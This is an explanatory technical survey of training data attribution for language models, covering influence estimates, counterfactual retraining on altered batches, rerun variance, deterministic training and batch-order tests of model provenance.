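Trajectory-specific leave-one-out describes a single run, but repeating the run with another seed gives a different model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that an influence method should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

Suppose a researcher trains many models on the pages about the Orrendal Bridge, and all of them give "Vesk" a probability of about 0.5. If the researcher leaves one of the pages out of training, half of the models give "Vesk" 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so a score based on the average would be zero, even though including the page makes the outcome much more predictable.

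Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of a test score with and without the example. They can measure the shift in the average, the change in variance or the overall distance between the two distributions. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the data point that changed the distribution most moved the average only modestly but made the models' predictions vary far more. A different point moved the average most. They also found handwritten digits whose removal reduced the variation between models with little effect on the average, and confirmed this by retraining.

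To avoid retraining for every example, they take a set of models trained on all the data, estimate how removing the example would shift each one, and compare the shifted set with the original. They can estimate the shift with either the step-by-step calculation or the classical influence function. They prove that the step-by-step calculation approaches the influence function during very long training with a falling learning rate, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that each batch is a fresh random draw from the whole dataset, so examples recur. In a single pass through the data, each example has one position in the training order, and estimates still need to take that position into account.

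This view also helps explain why all the methods that Bae and colleagues tested did badly when a single example was removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example has a tiny effect compared with the variation between runs. If runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.05 in log-likelihood and removing a page lowers the average by 0.001, it would take about 5,000 runs with the page and 5,000 without it to make the standard error of the estimated difference as small as the effect.

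Someone who wants to know why a particular published model changed at step 42,000 needs the score for that run. The distribution of scores across runs is more useful for supporting a general claim that certain pages teach models this fact, because one run could be unusual.

### Which examples build an attention head

A researcher can also estimate which examples affect a component inside the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads, which help a model continue repeated passages, and for the previous-token heads that supply them with information. They retrained the models to test their estimates.

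They first tracked how strongly each head showed the behaviour, and chose a window of training steps that included the sharp rise. They then replaced the loss on a test question with a score for the head. For an induction head, this score *f* is how much the head's output directly favours the right next token in random sequences that repeat. The influence of a training example on the head is

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\text{head}}L(z)^{\top}\,H_{\text{head}}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\text{head}}f$$

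This is the classical formula, restricted to the head's own weights. The minus sign makes the result positive when training on the example strengthens the head, because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Using only the head's weights keeps the calculation manageable but misses indirect effects, such as when text strengthens an induction head by first improving the previous-token head.

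The team scored every example in the window, without sampling, for four sizes of Pythia:

| Model | Steps scored | Examples scored | Top examples repeated | Step where the copies went in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 600 |

In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues inserted extra copies of the top examples. In another, they masked the top examples, so the model still processed them but their gradients did not change the weights. They masked as many examples as they repeated, except in the 160M model, where they masked 80,000. They say these interventions affected up to 10% of the data in the window, but the repetition in the 160M model came to about 12%. 100,000 sequences is only 0.07% of a full Pythia run.

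Masking the top examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Masking or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strengths in all the runs, so the top examples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed.

Most of the top examples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML files, computer code, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads need repetition in the training text. To check whether repetition was the whole explanation, Chen and colleagues inserted other examples that contained the same repeated groups of two and three tokens and came from similar sources. These helped less than the top-ranked examples, so the ranking must capture more than short repeated phrases.

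Examples chosen for one induction head also strengthened the others in the 14M model. In the 160M model, they strengthened some heads and weakened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tracking a single head could therefore be misleading in a larger model.

The team also measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50, a common measure of how well a model uses context. This score improved when they repeated the top examples and worsened when they masked them. They consider this causal evidence that induction heads help models use context. But the repetitive examples could have taught the models to use context in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible.

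They also had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 top examples for the 14M model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the window by 10% to 16% in all four sizes. Patterns from the 14M model raised the 160M model's score by 9.8%, while patterns from the 160M model itself raised it by 2.6%. A small model may therefore be enough to find useful text for a larger one. They also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 hours of processor time, but did not retrain those models to check the results.

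### When the last interval is not to blame

The 14M model's induction score rose sharply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. Chen and colleagues divided the window into stretches of 100 steps and found high-influence examples spread evenly over all of them, with no surge before or during the rise. A researcher with checkpoints on either side of the rise would naturally search the text between them, and would still find many repetitive examples with high influence.

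This even spread shows that the supply of useful text was constant, but it can't show whether the model was more responsive to that text at some steps than at others. The method scores all the examples with one set of weights, so, like the classical influence function, it doesn't account for when the model trained on them. Pythia's developers had also shuffled the text, so every stretch of training should contain about the same share of repetitive examples.

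Two retraining tests are more informative. In the first, the team replaced the high-influence examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random examples, so the original text at those steps had no special role. In the second, the team masked a random 95% of the examples, which left about 51 in each batch of 1,024, and the induction score still rose noticeably.

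Chen and colleagues conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation, and that high-influence examples speed this up. If so, the sharp rise comes once enough training has accumulated, and the text seen during the rise is no more responsible for the head than the text seen before it.

Before attributing the change to the last interval, a researcher should count the high-influence examples in several earlier intervals of the same length. If the counts are similar, the text in the last interval can't explain why the change happened then.

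For a rare fact, the comparison may give a different result. The invented model was trained on fourteen sequences about the Orrendal Bridge in its first 41,000 steps, or about one every 3,000 steps, and then on nine in the next 1,000. That cluster is a good reason to suspect the interval, but a fair test would remove the fourteen earlier sequences as well as the nine, separately and together.

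## Retraining from a checkpoint on altered batches

Word searches and gradient estimates help a researcher decide which documents to suspect. To test the suspicion, the researcher needs a counterfactual run, which repeats part of training with only the suspect text changed.

The amount of retraining depends on how early the suspect text appears in training. In the invented Orrendal Bridge example, replacing the nine sequences between steps 41,000 and 42,000 takes 1,000 steps of retraining. To replace the fourteen earlier sequences as well, the researcher would have to start before the first of them. If it appeared at step 3,000, that would take about 39,000 steps.

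### Pythia's pronoun swap

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues used retraining to study gender bias. They took four deduplicated Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and retrained them from checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training, which is the last 7%. The text and its order were the same, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried this over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

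One of their tests was WinoBias, whose sentences each mention two occupations and a pronoun. They measured how often a model gave the more stereotyped pronoun the higher probability. The swap lowered this rate at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, mostly in the larger models, which had been more biased before the swap. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

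The deduplicated models were in their second pass through the data by then, so they had already been trained on all of this text with its original pronouns. A change in the last 7% of training still altered their behaviour. They may have lost some of the association between occupations and gender, or they may simply have come to favour feminine pronouns after training on so few masculine ones. Swapping pronouns in both directions would help distinguish these explanations. The CrowS-Pairs scores also varied a lot during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not say whether the bias itself was varying or the test was unreliable.

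### Invented facts in OLMo

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measured the effect of a single exposure to a fact. To ensure that the models had not already been trained on the facts, the team had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. They prepared 15 test sentences for each passage. Five came directly from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. The score was the log-likelihood of the phrase at the end of each test sentence.

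They resumed training of OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each passage replaced part of the original text in a batch. Forty of the passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical wording, and forty appeared ten times in different wordings, with 100 steps between appearances. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 steps.

The log-likelihood rose soon after each exposure and then fell again. It took a few steps to reach its peak because the optimizer spreads the effect of a batch over later updates. Each new exposure added to what was left of the earlier gains. The gains were largest for the original sentences, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined information. The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

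To measure forgetting, the team calculated *R*, the share of the peak gain that remained after *t* more steps. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *t*:

$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

If *a* is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000. For the original sentences, *a* in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with varied wording, so the gain lasted slightly longer when the wording varied. After identical copies, the model forgot more slowly at 1.5 trillion tokens because the learning rate had fallen by then. When the team used the same constant learning rate at all three stages, the later checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly.

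They also compared the usual batches of 2,048 sequences with batches of 128. These are the results for identical copies in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens:

| | 2,048 sequences | 128 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| *a* for original sentences | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| *a* for paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| *a* for combined information | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Projected tokens until the gain on original sentences is gone | 105 billion | 2.8 billion |
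| The same in training steps | About 25,000 | About 11,000 |

The team concludes that large batches help models retain facts. The difference is a factor of 37 in tokens but only about 2.3 in steps, because a small batch contains a sixteenth as much text. The small-batch runs started with a fresh optimizer state, which made them unstable at first. That probably doesn't explain the faster forgetting, because *a* was also about 0.3 in other small-batch runs that restored the optimizer state. The projections are uncertain because they extend a line fitted to 1,500 steps of forgetting.

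If a fact comes up so rarely that each gain disappears before the next exposure, the model may never learn it. The Orrendal Bridge would come up more than often enough to avoid this. Before the nine sequences arrived, it appeared in the invented model's training data about once every 3,000 steps, and according to the large-batch fit, about 23% of a gain remains after that long. The fourteen early sequences could therefore have prepared the model to learn from the nine.

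### A procedure for text that the model really read

Adding invented facts shows what an exposure can do, but not which documents taught a model the facts it knows. Nadkarni and colleagues developed a general procedure for that question and tried it on OLMo 2 1B and 7B:

1. Test successive checkpoints on a benchmark and choose the items that the model learned at one of them.
2. Search the interval before that checkpoint for documents that match those items.
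3. Edit or replace the matching documents.
4. Go back to the checkpoint at the start of the interval, restore the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule, and train to the end of the interval on the altered text.
5. Do the same with the original text, and compare the two results on the chosen items.

The first step needs a rule for when a model has learned something. Nadkarni and colleagues count an item as "definitively learned" at a checkpoint if the model answers it correctly there, got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, and keeps getting it right up to a fixed later step (10,000 for the 1B model and 30,000 for the 7B model). This rule excludes any item the model got right, then wrong, then right again, so the results apply to items with unusually clean learning curves.

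The team retrained the 1B model for only 500 steps at a time and the 7B model for 150, all within the first 6,000 steps of training. They chose intervals in which the models learned many items, because effects are easier to detect across more items.

### Choosing the change

The smallest change is to edit a few words, as in the pronoun swap. This tests a precise hypothesis but may be too small to have a measurable effect. Replacing whole documents is more likely to change the model's behaviour, but it also changes how often other words and subjects appear. In an extreme case from 2023, which Nadkarni and colleagues cite, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of a pretraining dataset and trained a new model from scratch.

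To keep other differences small, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced each document with one of the same or nearly the same length from the next interval. The token counts matched exactly for over 96% of documents. The other replacements were a few tokens too long, so the researchers shifted the rest of the sequence later and cut off the end. If such a run continues into the next interval, the model will already have been trained on the borrowed documents.

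A researcher can also move documents earlier. If a model learned some facts at step 2,500, the researcher can replace unrelated documents from steps 1,500 to 2,000 with documents about those facts from steps 2,000 to 2,500. If the moved documents help the model learn the facts, the retrained model should know more of them at step 2,000 than the original did. Using both methods is a stronger test than using either alone, because general damage from the editing could explain a fall in accuracy but not a rise.

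### Finding the matching documents

For simple facts, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents that contained the names of both the subject and the object. In "the capital city of Greece is Athens", for example, the subject is Greece and the object is Athens.

Exam questions often have no such pair of names, so the team used two retrieval methods. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with a question and its answer, giving rare words more weight. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses a neural network to turn the question and the document into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. The team replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. Doubling that number made little difference in early trials.

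The researchers had GPT-5 judge up to 20 matching documents for each item. Depending on the benchmark and the search method, between 10% and 61% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and between 40% and 92% were at least on the same topic. BM25 found relevant documents more often than DPR. One of the researchers also judged a small sample by hand and agreed moderately well with GPT-5. For the retrieval methods, GPT-5 judged only the top 20 of the 1,000 documents they replaced, so the share of useful documents among the rest is probably lower.

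A counterfactual run may show no fall in accuracy because the documents did not matter, or because the search missed the ones that did. A clear fall is therefore easier to interpret.

### Control items

Replacing text could make a model worse at everything, so the researcher also needs items that the change should not affect. For simple facts, Nadkarni and colleagues used all the facts outside the target group as controls. The model's accuracy on these hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the documents were specifically related to the target facts.

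This control can detect broad damage but could miss a general slowdown in learning. The benchmark had about 9,250 facts, of which 62 to 367 were targets. If the altered text had also stopped the model from learning 100 other facts, accuracy on the controls would have fallen by only about one percentage point. A more sensitive control group would contain facts that the model learned in the same interval but that have no matching documents in it. Another useful control is to replace an equal number of random documents. Chen and colleagues used a similar control when they retrained models to test their estimates for induction heads.

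### Removing the names in a fact

The facts came from ParaRel, a benchmark of relations such as which country a place is in or which company makes a product. The model had to rank the right answer above the other candidates. The team tried three changes in four intervals, with five runs of each:

| Model and steps | Documents replaced because they named both subject and object | Documents replaced because they named either one | Share of tokens replaced in the previous case | Matching documents moved earlier, as a share of the interval |
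|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% | 24.0% | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% | 35.0% | 50.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% | 43.7% | 53.4% | 9.9% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% | 17.3% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

When the team replaced the documents that named both the subject and the object, the models learned fewer of the target facts in every interval. Accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. The documents in the last interval therefore helped, but the models learned many of the facts without them.

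One possible reason is that documents from before the interval still had a substantial effect. By the large-batch fit for invented facts, about 40% of the gain from an exposure remains after 500 steps, though OLMo 2 may forget at a different rate so early in training. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as the model connecting two names through a chain of several documents or learning from documents that use different names for the same things.

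Replacing every document that named either the subject or the object stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning the names cause the learning, even if they don't contain both. But this change replaced between 28% and 53% of the text in the interval, including nearly everything about the people and places involved, so it can't show which part of that text was necessary for learning the facts.

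A more precise experiment supports the importance of the pair of names. Instead of random replacements, the team used documents that expressed the same type of relation without the pair, such as documents about other capital cities. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so documents about other capitals apparently could not substitute for those that mentioned both Greece and Athens.

Moving matching documents earlier raised accuracy in all four intervals. Accuracy never reached 100%, although the models had originally learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

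### Exam questions

The team then used three sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA and SciQ cover science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of learned questions that the models answered correctly, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Original text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
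| MMLU, 1B | 160 | 89.8 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 2.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 77 | 84.8 ± 3.7 | 46.8 ± 2.1 | 57.1 ± 6.5 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 47 | 88.7 ± 2.0 | 70.2 ± 3.0 | 78.0 ± 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 50 | 78.0 ± 4.9 | 65.3 ± 4.1 | 70.0 ± 1.6 |
| SciQ, 1B | 424 | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 48.3 ± 2.3 | 59.4 ± 5.7 |
| SciQ, 7B | 353 | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 50.6 ± 2.4 | 55.0 ± 1.6 |

Replacing the matches lowered the average score in every case, by between 4 and 42 points. The scores were still far above the 25% to 28% a model would get by always choosing the most common option.

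BM25 had the larger effect throughout, which fits its better record at finding relevant documents. However, using BM25 meant replacing 60% to 80% more text than using DPR, because the documents it found were longer or more numerous. Part of its advantage may come from the amount of text alone. Replacing the same number of tokens with each method would be a fairer comparison.

In the opposite experiment, the team added matching documents from the next interval. With BM25, the 7B model's score rose from 12% to 59% on SciQ questions it had not yet learned, and from 14% to 54% on similar MMLU questions. The 1B model improved less, and with DPR its score on OpenBookQA fell slightly, though by less than the variation between runs.

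### Swapping pronouns in both directions

Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the pronoun experiment at an early stage of training and improved it in a way that helps answer the question left open by the Pythia study. They chose WinoBias sentence pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. For occupations the model associated with men, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in every document that mentioned the occupation. In a separate run, they did the reverse for occupations the model associated with women.

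The swap changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens. Bias fell in both models and in both directions, so a general preference for feminine pronouns can't be the whole explanation. The 1B model was more biased at first, and its bias fell more. The results for the 7B model are less certain because they come from only 29 sentence pairs in one direction and 18 in the other.

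The team didn't require the pronoun to refer to the person with the occupation. A page about a nurse and her brother would count, and the swap would change the pronouns for both of them. The experiment therefore shows that pronouns near an occupation affect the bias, but not whether they have to refer to someone in that occupation.

### Why identical reruns differ

The team chose these questions because the model had learned them, so the original checkpoint answered 100% of them correctly. When the team repeated the training from the same starting point, on the same text in the same order, the model answered only 78% to 90% correctly, as the original-text scores in the table above show.

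The differences begin with rounding. A computer rounds each result, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 leaves the large number unchanged, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives zero. Subtracting first gives 0.000001.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among many small processing units. In common software for calculating the gradients of attention layers, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies between runs. As Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum*, the order also depends on how developers divide the work among GPUs and on which routines the software selects. They got exactly the same result when they trained a model twice on two GPUs, but a different one when they used four. An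 outside researcher with fewer GPUs than the original developers should therefore expect different weights, even if the software always gives the same answer on one machine.

Tiny differences in the weights grow as training continues. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trained language models with an unusual method, reruns with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 in average log-likelihood per token. That difference changes a typical token's probability by only about 2%, but it can change the answer to a question when two options are nearly tied.

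Choosing questions by their score makes the problem worse. Questions that the model only just got right are more likely to qualify than questions it only just got wrong, and the model will get some of them wrong in a rerun. The reverse happened with questions chosen because the model had not learned them yet. It should have scored 0% on these, but it scored 12% to 21% in reruns on the original text.

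For this reason, researchers should never compare the altered run with the original checkpoint alone. On OpenBookQA, the 7B model scored 65.3% after the team replaced the BM25 matches. That is almost 35 points below the original checkpoint's 100%, but less than 13 points below the reruns.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between runs. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference that the researcher wants to detect, the number of runs needed for each version of the text is roughly

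$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For small numbers of runs the formula is slightly too optimistic, so the table uses the exact calculation for a t-test, a standard test of the difference between two averages:

| Real difference in accuracy | Runs per version if *s* is 2 points | Runs per version if *s* is 5 points |
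|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 3 | 6 |
| 5 points | 4 | 17 |
| 2 points | 17 | 100 |

Three runs are therefore enough to detect the largest effects that Nadkarni and colleagues found, but not the smallest. Two of the twelve falls in the question-answering table are not statistically significant by a t-test. Both involve DPR: the 1B model on MMLU and the 7B model on OpenBookQA. For the 7B model on OpenBookQA, the fall after replacing the BM25 matches is significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 23 points.

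Testing more questions can reduce the number of runs needed. Scores from reruns of the 7B model on the original text varied about half as much on 353 SciQ questions as on 50 OpenBookQA questions. If answers change between right and wrong independently, four times as many questions should halve the standard deviation, so the researcher would need only about a quarter as many runs. A score based on log-likelihood may also help.

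Repeating runs over a single interval shows only whether the altered text made a difference in that interval. To claim that such documents generally teach facts, a researcher should divide the available computing time among several intervals and groups of facts, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with four intervals.

### Training that repeats exactly

Engineers have made much progress on removing the noise itself. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish deterministic training, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible training, which gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware.

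Deterministic training is already practical. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end. PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, has a deterministic mode, but results are reproducible only on the same version and platform, and the mode stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic form. The slowdown depends on the operation. Qiang and colleagues report that fixing the order of additions slows the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%, and that their scheduling method makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster.

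Reproducing a run on different hardware takes more computation. Rhyner and colleagues got identical results from AMD and NVIDIA processors in 200-step runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that used 4-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic. In their larger tests, each step took 12% to 61% longer when results had to be exact.

The most useful release for counterfactual runs may be OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues published its training text, its code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. They fixed the order of the text so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine and check that the result matches. They had to restart training several times, and used the repeated steps to confirm that the weights were identical.

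Each step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs for most of the run. A single GPU of the same type, if equally efficient, would need about 22 minutes per step, or a day and a half for a 100-step interval. Rhyner and colleagues report that training this way took five to seven times as long as ordinary training. The model uses 8-bit arithmetic and performs worse than OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text, so some findings may not apply to more typical models.

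If training is exactly repeatable, a researcher no longer needs to rerun the original text, because the rerun would produce the published checkpoint. But one altered run is still not enough to measure the effect of the alteration. Changing even a single irrelevant word would alter the rounding in later steps, and the resulting model could differ from the published one about as much as ordinary reruns differ from each other. Repeating the altered run would give the same score every time, which could make a chance difference look reliable.

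The solution is to make several irrelevant changes for comparison. Suppose a researcher replaces the nine sequences about the Orrendal Bridge in one run, and nine randomly chosen sequences in each of 19 others. If the bridge sequences made no special difference, the run without them would have a one in twenty chance of giving "Vesk" the lowest probability of all twenty runs.

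## Using the recorded order to test where a model came from

Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text, so their predictions carry a faint trace of the batch order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether one model derives from another. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which older writing still shows.)

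Suppose a company says it trained its chatbot from scratch, but the developers of an open model suspect the company just fine-tuned their model. If they are right, the chatbot should predict text from late in their training run slightly better, on average, than text from early in it. If the company trained its chatbot independently, the order should make no difference, because the developers shuffled the texts randomly.

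### How the test works

The developers need their own batch order and a way to get probabilities from the suspect model. They then follow five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of sequences from the training data and note the step at which their model trained on each.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each sequence.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood from a reference model that they know to be independent of the training run.
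4. Calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training steps.
5. Convert the correlation to a p-value, the probability that an independent model would produce a correlation at least this high.

Here is an invented example with six texts and log-likelihoods per token:

| Text | Training step | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
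| Recipe | 5,000 | −2.40 | −2.41 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Software licence | 30,000 | −0.90 | −0.92 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Court ruling | 55,000 | −2.10 | −2.14 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Forum post | 80,000 | −3.20 | −3.23 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Poem | 105,000 | −3.50 | −3.55 | 0.05 | 5 |
| News report | 130,000 | −2.60 | −2.66 | 0.06 | 6 |

The suspect model's own scores have a correlation of −0.66 with the training step, because the later texts happen to be harder to predict. Subtracting the reference scores removes most of this difference in difficulty, which raises the correlation to 0.94.

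Six texts can appear in 720 orders. Only six of these give a correlation of at least 0.94, namely the one that matches the ranking of the differences perfectly and the five that differ from it by swapping two neighbours. The p-value is therefore 6/720, or 1 in 120.

This false-positive rate is exact because the developers shuffled their data at random. If the suspect model is independent of the shuffle, all 720 orders were equally likely, whatever scores the model gives. A developer who accuses another company whenever the p-value is 1 in 120 or lower therefore has exactly a 1 in 120 chance of wrongly accusing an independent model, even if that model was trained on the same texts in a different order.

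Other tests are less reliable in that situation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the text two models write, because derived models tend to keep behaving like the original. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this method on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the model's similarity score was 0.80 with a version trained independently on deduplicated data and 0.77 with a fine-tuned version. The method would have wrongly linked the two independent models, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

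The guarantee fails if the order was not random. CrystalCoder's developers put most of the Python and web code at the end, so any model that is good at code could seem to derive from CrystalCoder. Testing each stage of training separately, using only the shuffle within that stage, avoids this problem.

With large samples, nobody has to count the possible orders. For a correlation ρ over *n* texts, the team calculates

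$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up the p-value in a standard table, the t-distribution. This is strictly an approximation to counting the orders, but a very close one for large samples. The real correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, far weaker than in the example. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 texts and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

A good reference model greatly reduces the number of texts needed. In one test of the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard Pythia model of the same size, which was trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

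### Results on fine-tuned models

The team tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. According to the paper's summary, the p-values were at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions, four from Pythia and three from OLMo.

All four Pythia exceptions had 1.4 billion parameters. The fine-tuning that hid the origin of three of them also made those models much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. One had a p-value of about 0.6, so a high p-value doesn't prove that a suspect model came from somewhere else. The three OLMo exceptions had p-values below 0.0001, which would still be convincing in most disputes.

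The trace left by the order of the training data can survive a lot of further training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable at step 140,000, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. OLMo 7B retained a trace of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens.

The test also all but settles the question about the label of Pythia's deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model. These are the p-values for three versions:

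| Version tested | Order of the standard Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| Labelled deduplicated | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Deduplicated, first release (v0) | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

The current model labelled "deduplicated" was evidently trained on the standard Pile, while the first release is labelled correctly. But the test can't show whether the first two versions came from separate training runs, because it identifies a batch order, not a particular set of weights. It also can't show which size of Pythia a derived model started from, because all eight sizes share an order. If the order is public, someone could train a new model from scratch in that order and get a positive result without copying any weights.

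Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its probabilities. In that case, the developers can give the model the start of a training text many times and count how often it produces the right next token. For OLMo 7B, one attempt per text was enough to get a p-value of 0.00016 from 3 million texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test on 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model.

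A company can also benefit from someone else's model through distillation, which means training its own model on text the other one generated. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports that the order test's three lead authors found a signal in pilot experiments only when the amount of generated text was enormous, possibly as large as the original training set. The order test is therefore of little use against distillation. Potts also leaves open whether someone could cheaply hide a copied model by editing its weights.

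### When only generated text is available

Sometimes the developers have only text that the suspect model may have written, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this case.

One test searches the training data for phrases of up to eight tokens that also appear in the suspect text. It then correlates the number of matches in each batch with the batch order, since models are more likely to repeat phrases from recent training batches. This requires no retraining. The paper states that the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of suspect text, but its results for the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B are less encouraging. With 640,000 tokens from the checkpoint at step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.3. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and to 0.002 with 6.4 million. After another 43,000 steps of training, even 19.2 million tokens gave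 a median of 0.29. The test can't identify the model behind a single account, though the team suggests using it to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a model.

The other test needs far less text but some retraining. The developers go back to a checkpoint near the end of their run and repeat the rest several times, with the remaining data in a new random order each time. If the suspect text came from their model, the original should predict it unusually well compared with the retrained copies:

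$$z=\frac{L_0-\bar L}{s}$$

Here *L*₀ is the original model's log-likelihood for the text, and the other two terms are the average and standard deviation for the copies. In experiments with models of only 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens. The test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as were used in its pretraining.

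For larger models, the team used three existing versions of OLMo 2 whose data was shuffled differently in the final training phase. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model. These figures overstate the evidence because each comparison used only two copies, and a standard deviation estimated from two numbers is very unreliable. If the scores follow a normal distribution, accounting for this raises the p-values to about 0.15 and 0.12. The method may well work on large models, but a convincing result would need more copies.

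### Checking a developer's training record

All of these tests assume that the developers' record is genuine. A dishonest developer could sort texts by how well a rival's model predicts them, present the result as its own batch order, and find an almost perfect correlation. Publishing the order before any dispute would prevent this.

Regulators and customers may also want to check a record, for example to find out whether a developer trained on prohibited data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of checks. The developer gives an auditor the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor looks for signs of falsification without repeating the whole run.

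They require the developer to calculate the seed from the data:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ r\big)$$

*H* is a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable code. The *d* terms are the training texts, ∘ joins the codes together, and *r* is a number the developer chooses. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the batch order. If the developer later removes an embarrassing document from the list, the seed changes and produces a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints.

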